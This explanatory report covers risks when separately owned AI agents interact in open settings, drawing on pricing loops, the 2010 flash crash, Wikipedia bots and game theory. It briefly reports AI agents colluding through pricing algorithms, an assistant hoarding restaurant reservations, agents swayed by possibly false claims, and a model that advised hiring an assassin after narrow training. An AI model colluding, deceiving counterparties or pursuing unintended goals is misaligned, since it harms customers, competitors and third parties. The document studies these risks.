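# Risks when separately built AI systems interact in the open world

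## What counts as separate AI systems interacting in the open?

AI systems that belong to different organisations now interact in online shops, in markets, in shared code and on public roads. Most of these settings developed for human use. Researchers who work on multi-agent risk study the harm these interactions can cause, including when every system works as its maker intended.

An everyday example is a customer who asks an AI assistant to find and buy a tent. The assistant compares products and then deals with an AI sales assistant on an outdoor shop's website. The two assistants run on language models (the type of AI behind chatbots, which learns from very large amounts of text) from different companies. The customer wants a good tent at a low price, while the shop wants to make a profit, perhaps by selling a particular tent that has been in its warehouse since spring.

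Both assistants are *agents*, which are AI systems that plan, act through tools or a body, observe the result and continue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to decide what counts as an agent. It includes driverless cars and chess engines but excludes a language model that answers a single prompt. The study itself covers only agents with a language model at the core. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, says that it is not always clear what separates agents from other AI systems, and uses the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed ones.

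An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a customer or a shop. Its *counterparty* is the other agent in the interaction, whose design and owner are usually unknown. *Separate systems* are AI systems that different parties build or run, with no joint training and no common controller. An *open environment* is a setting that systems may enter or leave, where no single party sets or enforces the rules for all of them.

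Parts of the tent scene already exist. Walmart's shopping agent, Sparky, works inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. Payments Dive reported that a user can start with a question to ChatGPT and finish in a Walmart environment that handles the account and the payment. Walmart (2026) also announced a shopping service inside Google's Gemini, which connects to the retailer through a shared technical standard. eWeek's *Walmart* reported that Walmart had not disclosed which model Sparky runs on, so it is unclear whether two different companies' models interact in these arrangements.

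AI agents have so far handled only a tiny volume of shopping. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Over the same shopping period a year earlier, Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. The agents are also unreliable. When the card company Visa sent 22 personal shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). That figure measures how well an agent understands its own customer, not what happens when two agents with different principals deal with each other, on which retail has so far produced little evidence. *Retailers split on AI checkout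 options amid mixed results* (Axios, 2026) described how OpenAI has pulled back from letting people complete purchases within ChatGPT, so the present arrangement looks more like one system handing a customer to another than like two systems negotiating.

### One owner, several owners, no common authority

A company can also run a team of agents by itself. In programming, one agent commonly divides a job into pieces and starts worker agents to do them in parallel. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) describe such teams as closed systems under a single plane of control, and contrast them with open systems, where agents from many developers work together. Closed teams fail fairly often, and Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of failures came from agents misunderstanding or failing to inform each other. But the company chose the models, wrote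 the instructions and can read every log. If two agents keep misreading each other's notes, an engineer can require a fixed format.

The shop cannot do that to the customer's assistant. To describe how much control is missing in a given case, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum of common governance that binds any two of the agents:

| Tier | Who governs | Basis for trusting a counterparty |
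|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Knowing where the agent comes from |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate or a platform sets | A shared framework or mediator |
| Open environments | No central authority; common standards are voluntary | Verification, or no trust at all |

A company has less control when its agents interact with those of other organisations. It still commands its own agents, but it cannot inspect the design or current state of a partner's agent, and the two companies' logs are not automatically linked. It also cannot, on its own, take back a payment or a customer record that has passed to another organisation. Common rules partly make up for this. Reid and colleagues draw a comparison with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic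 control systems but is routine because an international body supplies a framework for both.

Without agreed rules, there is no one to vouch for an unfamiliar agent. An owner can then no longer assume they know whose agent their own is dealing with, whether somebody has tampered with it, or whether it is an AI agent at all.

The tent purchase can be federated or open, depending on how the assistant reaches the shop. If a known customer's assistant logs in under the shop's terms of use, the purchase falls under federated governance in this scheme. If an assistant uses the shop's public chat window unannounced, for a customer the shop has never dealt with, the shop is in an open environment. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a tier by its own decision about where to deploy. But they also warn that a business may build a customer service system for human customers, count it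 as singular governance, and be wrong from the day a customer sends an agent instead. In that case the customer has made the decision, and the business may not notice.

### How one system affects another

Agents can interact through any channel that lets one change what another does or knows. Four channels matter most, and only one of them looks like a conversation.

The most obvious way for agents to interact is by direct message, as when the customer's assistant asks whether the tent will arrive by Friday and the shop's assistant replies. Even a straightforward exchange can mislead, because two organisations may attach different meanings to the same word. Reid and colleagues give the example of a data field labelled "deadline", which one side might read as the day of dispatch and the other as the day of arrival. Each agent would then act correctly on its own reading.

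Agents also affect each other by changing an environment they share. When one agent edits a file, books the last delivery slot or stops a car in a narrow street, it changes another agent's options. Reid and colleagues observe that assistants working for different employees within a company already interact this way through shared documents, calendars and code, although hardly any company has deliberately connected them.

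Public signals such as prices and ratings reach many agents at once. In a thought experiment by Reid and colleagues, thousands of shopping agents watch the same few energy suppliers. When one supplier lowers its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. The rush leads the supplier to raise its price, and the agents all leave for whichever supplier is now cheapest. The agents send each other no messages. Each step requires only that they follow the same signal with the same aim.

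The last channel is shared tools and models. Agents look up services in public directories and call them as needed, so a faulty price-comparison tool can mislead agents whose owners have no connection with each other. Other agents increasingly write these tools. Among tools that use one common connection standard, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to research from the UK's AI Security Institute that Reid and colleagues cite. Two agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same moment, even though nothing passes between them.

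Systems can therefore affect each other even when neither has any representation of the other. Reid and colleagues call this *substrate coupling*, where the substrate is whatever medium the agents share. In the energy example, even a company that records every message its agent sends and receives would find nothing unusual.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in such interactions by the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Reid and colleagues also use the terms miscoordination and collusion, but they have no category called conflict. They group collusion with failures caused by clashing interests, under the broader heading of strategic and incentive failures.

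*Miscoordination* is a failure to act together despite compatible aims. For example, two cars trying to let an ambulance through can block it if one pulls left and the other pulls right. Hammond and colleagues simulated this with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one trained on the American convention of yielding to the right and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experiment shows that two systems can fail together even when each follows a sensible rule, but it doesn't measure how often real cars would clash, because the researchers introduced the conflicting conventions themselves.

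*Conflict* is harm that arises because the parties' aims or instructions are incompatible. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gains a little convenience, while the restaurants hold empty tables and other diners can't get one. Better communication would not prevent this, because the assistant understands the situation and is doing what its user wants. Their technical definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one. It covers any outcome, among parties with partly different aims, that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another, so a wasted opportunity counts even if nobody fights.

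*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that harms others or defeats the purpose of the setting. Markets are the standard example, because buyers depend on sellers competing. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose where two or three stations shared a local market, even though the algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. Economists read this as a sign that the software had learned to avoid price wars.

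Sorting a failure into one of the three classes depends on the agents' aims, which outsiders often cannot see. Two delivery robots that block each other in a doorway may be miscoordinating, or each may have instructions never to give way. Some failures fall outside all three classes because an agent is incompetent or an attacker has taken it over. Hammond and colleagues treat these weaknesses separately.

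### What "unstructured" means

An *unstructured* interaction has no fixed list of participants, actions, goals or rules. Chess, by contrast, has two players, a known set of moves, opposite goals and a rulebook. Game theory models normally begin with a list of all four, which is one reason their predictions may not apply to unstructured interactions.

Participants come and go. OpenClaw, free software that appeared in January 2026 and lets anyone run a personal agent, can check its user in for a flight or work through a company's customer service system, and no register lists which counterparties are acceptable. The range of possible actions isn't fixed either, because an agent may follow a link from a counterparty and gain a tool or channel that its owner never considered. Each agent's goals are set in private instructions. Sites also differ on whether they allow agents at all. Marketplace's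 *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that some shopping sites accept agents and others, including Amazon, block them.

Openness is a matter of degree. Traffic law applies on roads and consumer law applies in shops, whether or not a machine is involved. But no single party in these places knows which AI systems are present and can make all of them follow rules written for their interactions.

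### Three questions to ask of any evidence

Most experiments take place in conditions far more controlled than the open world. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* pointed out in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, and that most of the dynamics it warned about had not yet emerged. According to researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, part of the reason for testing in isolation is that a proper test needs agents from several laboratories, while most safety evaluations happen inside one and no framework requires or enables laboratories to test their agents together. Readers therefore have to check how closely an experiment's conditions resemble the open world.

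The two simulated drivers were copies of one model with different training added, so they were not built entirely separately. Copies may interpret each other's behavior unusually well, or share a blind spot that separately built systems would not. Systems from different developers are not necessarily independent either. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

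One question is whether the systems have separate owners. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, agents from several AI companies share a digital workspace and have internet access, but Sage runs them all and could stop them all. When agents have rival owners, their instructions conflict, there are secrets to keep, and no one has the authority to stop every agent. These conditions are absent among the Village's resident agents.

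Some of these systems interacted in the real world and others in a test. The petrol stations were businesses competing in a real market, so that finding is evidence from actual use, which no simulation can provide. Their pricing software, however, was much simpler than a present-day agent. Causes are also harder to establish in real settings, because nobody can rerun the German petrol market without the algorithms. By contrast, Hammond and colleagues could rerun the ambulance scenes without the special training, and the failures nearly vanished.

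## What happened when simpler automated systems met?

Automated systems with different owners affected each other well before language models could act as agents. Some of the best-documented cases come from Amazon's bookshop, an American futures exchange and Wikipedia. All of them happened in real use, and most of the programs followed rules simple enough that outsiders could later work out what had gone wrong.

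### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Used copies started at $35.54, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, but the two new copies, from separate sellers called profnath and bordeebook, cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen tracked the prices and found that once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, according to a blog post by Druett (2011), bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

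Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge enough to cover that purchase and make a profit.

The trouble is that each rule took the other's result as its starting point. One full cycle multiplies either price by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

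Each cycle raises the price by about 27%, so after *n* cycles a starting price *P* becomes *P* × 1.2684ⁿ. A $100 book costs about $1,080 after ten cycles, $125,000 after thirty and $18.5 million after 51. At one cycle a day, it passes $20 million in a little over seven weeks, when the 52nd cycle raises it to about $23.4 million. The formula also fits the real prices. Ten cycles raise $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the peak, on 18 April, as $23,698,655.93.

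Prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If bordeebook had added less than about 0.17%, both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero instead. Neither rule seems to have included a maximum price.

The loop ended when somebody noticed. AskWoody, a computing newsletter, reported that profnath's price dropped to $106.23 on 19 April and that bordeebook's soon followed, to $134.97. That is again about 1.2706 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was apparently still running. The damage was small, since readers could still buy a used copy. But both sellers had set prices too high to make a sale, whereas the German petrol stations' software kept prices at a level customers paid. If Eisen guessed correctly, this was miscoordination, because bordeebook's plan only worked while profnath charged a price that a buyer would pay.

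### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that $1 trillion in market value briefly vanished. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a reconstruction that October, and MarketWatch ran an edited summary of it in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

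Traders were already nervous that day about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion the same company had used a mix of human traders and programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

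A rule to sell faster only when volume rises is less cautious than it looks, because volume measures how often contracts change hands, and a busy market may contain few buyers who want to keep them. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely build up a combined position of more than three or four thousand contracts, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they resold about 2,000 of them. Along with the fund's program and other sellers, they drove the price down 3% in four minutes. Their rapid trading also raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

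By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were trading contracts with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000, about half of all E-Mini trading in that time, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7% during those seconds. Duffy (2010), in testimony to the US Senate for the exchange's operator, CME, described a drop of 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second.

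A safeguard in the exchange's own software then halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the regulators also presented the pause as evidence that a halt can work. The fund's program kept selling under the same rule until about 2:51, but it did much less harm now that there were buyers.

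Pauses made matters worse in the market for individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their own automatic pauses, and falling prices triggered many of them at about the same time. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed most of the remaining offers to buy and sell. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, because the only prices left were placeholders that firms posted to meet a duty to quote prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

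The cause is still disputed. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader of the data company Nanex called the fund's program a red herring. He blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds. CME Group maintained that its markets had functioned properly. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, held that there was no single culprit. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating E-Mini prices through large orders he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and manipulation the following year.

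Transaction records provide firmer evidence about the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared E-Mini trades on 6 May with those of the previous three days and found that these traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This makes it unlikely that their programs malfunctioned. They seem to have traded normally in a market with far fewer buyers than usual.

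### Bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia provides a much larger sample. Volunteers there run programs called bots that correct spelling, undo vandalism and maintain links, and anyone can look up a bot's edits. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied 1,549 bots across 13 language editions over roughly the encyclopedia's first ten years. They counted *reverts*, edits that undo somebody's work by restoring an earlier version of an article. They used software to find versions whose full text exactly matched that of an earlier one.

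On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over ten years, while a human reverted other humans an average of 3 times. But bots make far more edits, and Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that reverts are a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. The higher count therefore does not show that bots are more prone to conflict than people.

However, reverts between bots were more often mutual than reverts between humans. The researchers measured the imbalance in each pair of editors by taking the difference between the number of times each had reverted the other and dividing it by the pair's total reverts. If one bot reverts another six times and is reverted four times, the imbalance is 2/10, or 0.2. If only one of them ever reverts, it is 1. Most human pairs scored 1, while many bot pairs scored much lower. Some exchanges between bots lasted for years, typically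 with a month between reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted these exchanges as conflict, and thought they probably happened because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2016 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another in articles across seven language editions. In 93.9% of these cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on that article. Half of all the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit, which is slower than one would expect if the bots were fighting.

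They then looked at what the bots were doing. Press reports had presented Xqbot and DarknessBot as opponents, partly because of a page about relations between Japan and the United States. A human editor had renamed the main article by adding spaces around a dash. An older title still forwarded readers to the previous name, so Xqbot changed it to forward to the new one. Months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the forwarding page back. This counts as a revert, but the two bots were running the same code to do the same job, and any disagreement was between the human editors over punctuation.

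Link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. Geiger and Halfaker sorted them by searching for more than 60 patterns in the short notes that bots leave with their edits, and checked samples by hand. They concluded that at most 4% of the reverts were conflicts between bots, and estimated the true figure at about 0.5%. The lower estimate leaves out reverts made 180 days or more after the edit, so it could miss some very slow conflicts. Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and one worked for the foundation that runs the site. But they published their code and data, and even 4% is far too little to show that bot wars were widespread.

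The two studies also counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues added up the reverts between two bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at one article at a time. Two link-fixing bots may each update the other's work on hundreds of different pages without either ever reverting the other back on the same page. Totals for the whole encyclopedia would still show them reverting each other about equally.

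Some conflicts between bots were real. In July 2016, AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II reverted each other 41 times in four days on an article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations, and 396 times across 15 pages. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archive links to references, but a bug made it delete part of each reference, which AnomieBOT then repaired. Mathbot and FrescoBot kept changing the same links between a longer and a shorter form for two and a half years. Their owners were not in a dispute, and Mathbot's owner fixed the problem once somebody pointed it out.

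Logs can therefore make harmless edits look like conflict and harmful edits look like repairs. In March 2013, a program named Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. Geiger and Halfaker explain that it was removing links that a new central database had made redundant, and that Wikipedia's volunteers had approved the work in advance. Cyberbot II, however, was damaging references while its notes described the edits as rescuing sources. A log shows that one program undid another's work, but not what the programs' owners wanted. Quick, repeated reversals on the same page were a better sign of trouble than the total number of reverts.

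Geiger and Halfaker could check the owners' intentions because Wikipedia keeps public records of bot approvals and discussions. Companies rarely publish anything similar about their agents. An outsider who sees one company's agent cancel another's booking would have much less evidence for calling it a conflict.

### What the cases have in common

In each case, a program responded to something that other programs were changing, such as a price, the volume of trade or the text of a page. Most of the programs' rules were reasonable by themselves, though Cyberbot II's bug was the clearest exception. Programs could also interfere with each other without being rivals. Taha Yasseri, who worked on the first Wikipedia study, noted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots were not competing and all aimed to improve the encyclopedia.

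No single party controlled all the programs, but some parties could interrupt them. The exchange could halt trading for everyone, Wikipedia's administrators could block any bot, and either bookseller could change its own price.

Speed was decisive in the flash crash, since nobody can read a screen and react in half a second. It mattered less in the other cases, where the book's price rose once a day and FrescoBot returned to Mathbot's links only every month or two. Those loops lasted because nobody was checking, and a slow loop can do as much damage as a fast one if its owners check it rarely enough.

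### What language-model agents add

A language-model agent might have avoided the bookselling loop, because it could recognise that $2 million is far too much for a genetics textbook. But such agents can fail in ways that the older programs could not.

Bordeebook's rule could only set a price. An AI agent in the same position might also rewrite the listing, buy the rival's copy, complain to Amazon or message the rival.

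Language-model agents can also persuade each other. Profnath had no way to persuade bordeebook's program to stop multiplying by 1.270589. But a language-model agent reads its counterparty's messages, and it may change its offer if told that another buyer is waiting, whether or not that is true.

Eisen could work out both pricing rules by watching the prices, and the calculation of 52 cycles works because the multipliers stay the same. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same offer when the wording changes, even if nobody is trying to persuade it. Watching one for a week would show how it responded to that week's messages, which may be a poor guide to the next week. Predictions of what two such agents will do have to start from their aims and options rather than from their past behavior.

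## How far does game theory describe these interactions?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It starts from each party's aims and options, and it gives clear predictions when a situation fits its assumptions. Open environments violate most of these assumptions to some degree, and researchers disagree about how much of the theory needs rebuilding.

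### Games and equilibria

A *game* is a mathematical model with four parts, which Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use to sort research on language-model agents:

- The players, N = {1, …, n}, are the parties that make decisions.
- The strategies, Sᵢ, are the options open to player i.
- The payoffs, uᵢ, give player i a number for every combination of strategies the players might choose. A higher number means an outcome that player i likes better.
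- The information is what each player knows when it chooses.

A player may also choose between actions at random, with fixed probabilities. This is called a *mixed strategy*. Its payoff is the average payoff across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, the strategies s* form an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

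uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*)

where s₋ᵢ* stands for what all the other players do.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each.

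### Two cars on a one-lane street

Suppose two driverless cars from different companies meet head-on in a street with room for only one. Each can go or wait. If both go, they collide, which costs each of them 10. If one goes and the other waits, the car that goes loses nothing and the car that waits loses 1. If both wait, neither gets through and each loses 3. Car A's payoff comes first in each cell:

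| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −10, −10 | 0, −1 |
| **Car A waits** | −1, 0 | −3, −3 |

If car B waits, car A gets 0 by going and −3 by waiting, so it should go. If car B goes, car A gets −10 by going and −1 by waiting, so it should wait. Car B faces the same choice. The two equilibria without randomness are therefore A going while B waits and B going while A waits. Each company slightly prefers its own car to go first, but both prefer either order to a deadlock or a crash.

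There is also a mixed equilibrium. Car A has no reason to prefer one action only if going and waiting give the same average payoff. If car B goes with probability p, those averages are:

- Going: −10p + 0(1 − p) = −10p
- Waiting: −1p − 3(1 − p) = 2p − 3

They are equal when 12p = 3, so p = 1/4, and the same calculation applies to the other car. Both cars therefore wait 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the time, or about 56%. One of them gets through 6/16 of the time, and they collide 1/16 of the time.

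The payoffs don't favour either car, so deciding which should go first requires a convention, such as a rule that the car heading uphill has priority. If each car had priority half the time, the average loss would be 0.5 per car, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium. Without a convention, the mixed equilibrium is the only one that treats the two cars alike, and it leads to deadlock more than half the time. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a real standoff between Waymo, Zoox and Tesla robotaxis in Austin in October 2026 as the first three-way one on film.

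The model also implies that, without a convention, the cars would block each other more often if both companies made them weigh a crash more heavily. If a collision counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, each car would go only one time in 34, and both would wait 94% of the time.

### Testing the assumptions

The street game has two players, and each knows that the other is there. In an open environment, the counterparty may be unfamiliar. *Bayesian games* partly address this. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) describes them as games in which each player has a private *type*, such as its role or level of skill, and the others update their beliefs about that type as they watch the player act. Car A might believe, for example, that car B is built either always to go or always to wait. By the calculation above, A should go only if it thinks there is less than a one in four chance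 that B always goes. But somebody has to list the possible types in advance, and the list may not include a car with an unfamiliar design. The usual model also assumes that all players start with the same estimate of how common each type is.

It can even be unclear whether two agents make separate decisions. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself. Under the standard analysis, the agent should defect. But the copy will probably make the same choice, which suggests that cooperating would earn 3 and defecting only 1. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. Similarity does harm on the one-lane street, because two identical cars that follow the same fixed rule and see the same situation will both go or both wait. Neither can let the other through unless something distinguishes them.

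The list of actions is harder to repair. Hao and colleagues point out that a language-model agent's options are open-ended because they include any text it might write. One extra option can overturn a prediction. Suppose a car could also reverse out of the street, with a loss of 2 whatever the other car does. In the mixed equilibrium, going and waiting both bring an average loss of 2.5, so each car would do better to reverse, and the mixed equilibrium no longer holds. Economists have models of *unawareness*, in which each player knows only some of the actions and may discover others during play. These models describe how a player reasons with an incomplete list, but the modeller still needs the complete one.

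Payoffs are uncertain because people give agents vague instructions. A customer who asks for a good tent at a low price has not said how much extra to pay for delivery by Friday. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing a contract, which can never cover every eventuality. They add that developers cannot be sure what goals a trained model pursues, and that an agent's preferences might change during a game. They cite one study in which language models chose as if they had consistent preferences, and another that challenged the idea that those preferences are stable.

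Owners can also choose their agents' payoffs to gain an advantage. Hadfield and Koh describe a *preference selection game*, in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain with each other. Something similar could happen between carmakers. If one company built its cars never to give way, a rival's cars would do best to wait every time. If both companies built their cars this way, the cars would crash. A model would have to include the companies as players, as well as the cars, to predict the result.

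Most game theory also assumes *common knowledge*, meaning that every player knows the game, knows that the others know it, knows that they know this, and so on. But two cars may treat the same street as different games. One might take the car in front for a rival waiting its turn, while the other has mistaken the scene for roadworks and is waiting for a signal. In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh noted that there was little research on what AI agents believe about each other's beliefs.

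*Level-k* models, which Zhu mentions as one way to describe limited rationality, do not assume common knowledge. A level-0 player follows a simple default, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level below. If the default on the street is to wait, a level-1 car goes and a level-2 car waits. A level-1 car can therefore pass a level-2 car, but two cars at the same level always fail to coordinate. Two level-1 cars collide, for example, and two level-2 cars block each other.

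Finally, the theory assumes that each player chooses a best response to what it expects the others to do. But language models generate their choices partly at random and are sensitive to wording. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, deals with this by having players choose prompts, or written instructions, instead of actions. A fixed language model turns each prompt into probabilities of different actions. In equilibrium, no player gains by changing its prompt while the others keep theirs.

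Suppose two companies can each give their car one of two prompts. A cautious prompt makes the car go 10% of the time, and an assertive one makes it go 60% of the time. The best reply to a cautious car is an assertive one, and the best reply to an assertive car is a cautious one, so it is an equilibrium for one company to choose each prompt. The cars would still both wait 36% of the time and collide 6% of the time. If the companies could control the cars' actions directly, they could agree on who goes first and avoid both problems. Zhu's model keeps the idea of equilibrium, but using it requires measuring how each AI model responds to each prompt.

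### Agents that can read each other's code

Software has one advantage over people in these games because one program can inspect another before acting. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both cooperate. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once.

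This arrangement is fragile because a single changed character would make the programs defect, and separately built agents would almost never have identical code. A sturdier program cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When it meets itself, it has to simulate a program that is simulating it, but each simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain therefore eventually stops, and both programs cooperate. Tsimerman's lecture *Some new results in Open Source Game Theory* (2026) presented results on bounded versions of agents like these.

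Few commercial agents could use this approach today, because their owners would have to reveal the agents' code and private instructions, which might include the highest price a customer will pay. Even then, reading the code might not help much. Hadfield and Koh note that a language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers and that how it works is still largely mysterious. A counterparty could learn more by running a copy of the model many times, but it would need access to the same model, instructions and context.

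### Does AI need a new game theory?

Hadfield and Koh expect that predicting how AI agents will behave in an economy will take new methods and theories. They argue that there is too little evidence on how current models behave, and that findings about one generation may not apply to the next. They also warn that small differences between AI agents and people can have large effects once many agents respond to each other. Their most serious concern is that an agent may not pursue the goal its developer intended. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has likewise called for a new kind of game theory for interacting agents.

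Conitzer and Oesterheld consider game theory the most natural foundation for the subject. They expect interactions between AI systems to become more sophisticated as the systems improve, which would make the theory more useful. To illustrate its use, they imagine two agents that provide a service together. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice determines the quality of the service. An agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose lower than the other agent, 2 if the choices were equal and 0 if it chose higher.

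If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because the bonus is worth more than the lost quality. The same reasoning applies at 6, 5 and so on down, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Yet each agent's payoff is always within 4 points of the quality people want, and a longer scale could make that gap arbitrarily small relative to the range. Someone who checked either agent alone would therefore find its goals almost right.

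Conitzer and Oesterheld also want new work on the theory's foundations, partly because AI agents can be copied and can read code, and Hadfield and Koh use the idea of equilibrium throughout their chapter. The two sides differ mainly in how far they trust agents to act on known goals. The quality example is useful without a precise forecast of any agent's behavior, because it shows that the bonus rewards cutting quality, and a designer could remove the bonus in advance. Predicting what two unfamiliar agents will do when they meet requires much more of the theory.

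### A proof about repeated play

Repetition can make cooperation stable. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player that defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If it values each round γ times as much as the one before, cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

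which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3. Players who care enough about the future can therefore cooperate in equilibrium.

Players in a repeated game can also defect forever in equilibrium. Results called *folk theorems* show that repeated games usually have a vast number of equilibria, so players still have to settle on one. Conitzer and Oesterheld also cite a model of players in a social network, in which a gradual change in conditions can suddenly take the group from full cooperation to none.

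Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proved that agents can approach an equilibrium in repeated play without any special training for it. The main result for known payoffs has these conditions:

- The same players repeat the same game endlessly, have a finite number of actions and see every move.
- The game is not in a class called MM*, in which learning about opponents and responding well to them can be incompatible. Rock-paper-scissors is an excluded game, while the one-lane street qualifies.
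- Each agent starts with a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one. As play goes on, the agent rules out the wrong ones that would call for a different response.
- The agent repeatedly picks one strategy from the list, with a probability that matches how likely it now seems, and follows a best response to it.

Play then eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game and stays there. Kang extended this finding to agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy private results, provided the true payoffs are also on a finite list.

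An open environment is unlikely to meet all of these conditions. An unfamiliar counterparty's true strategy may not be among those the other players consider possible. Rival robotaxi fleets do meet repeatedly in the same city, but the proof assumes that each player's way of learning and deciding is fixed from the start, and a software update can change it. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the players take to reach an equilibrium or determine which one they reach. On the one-lane street, for example, two cars that each waited 9/16 of the time in every round would already be in equilibrium.

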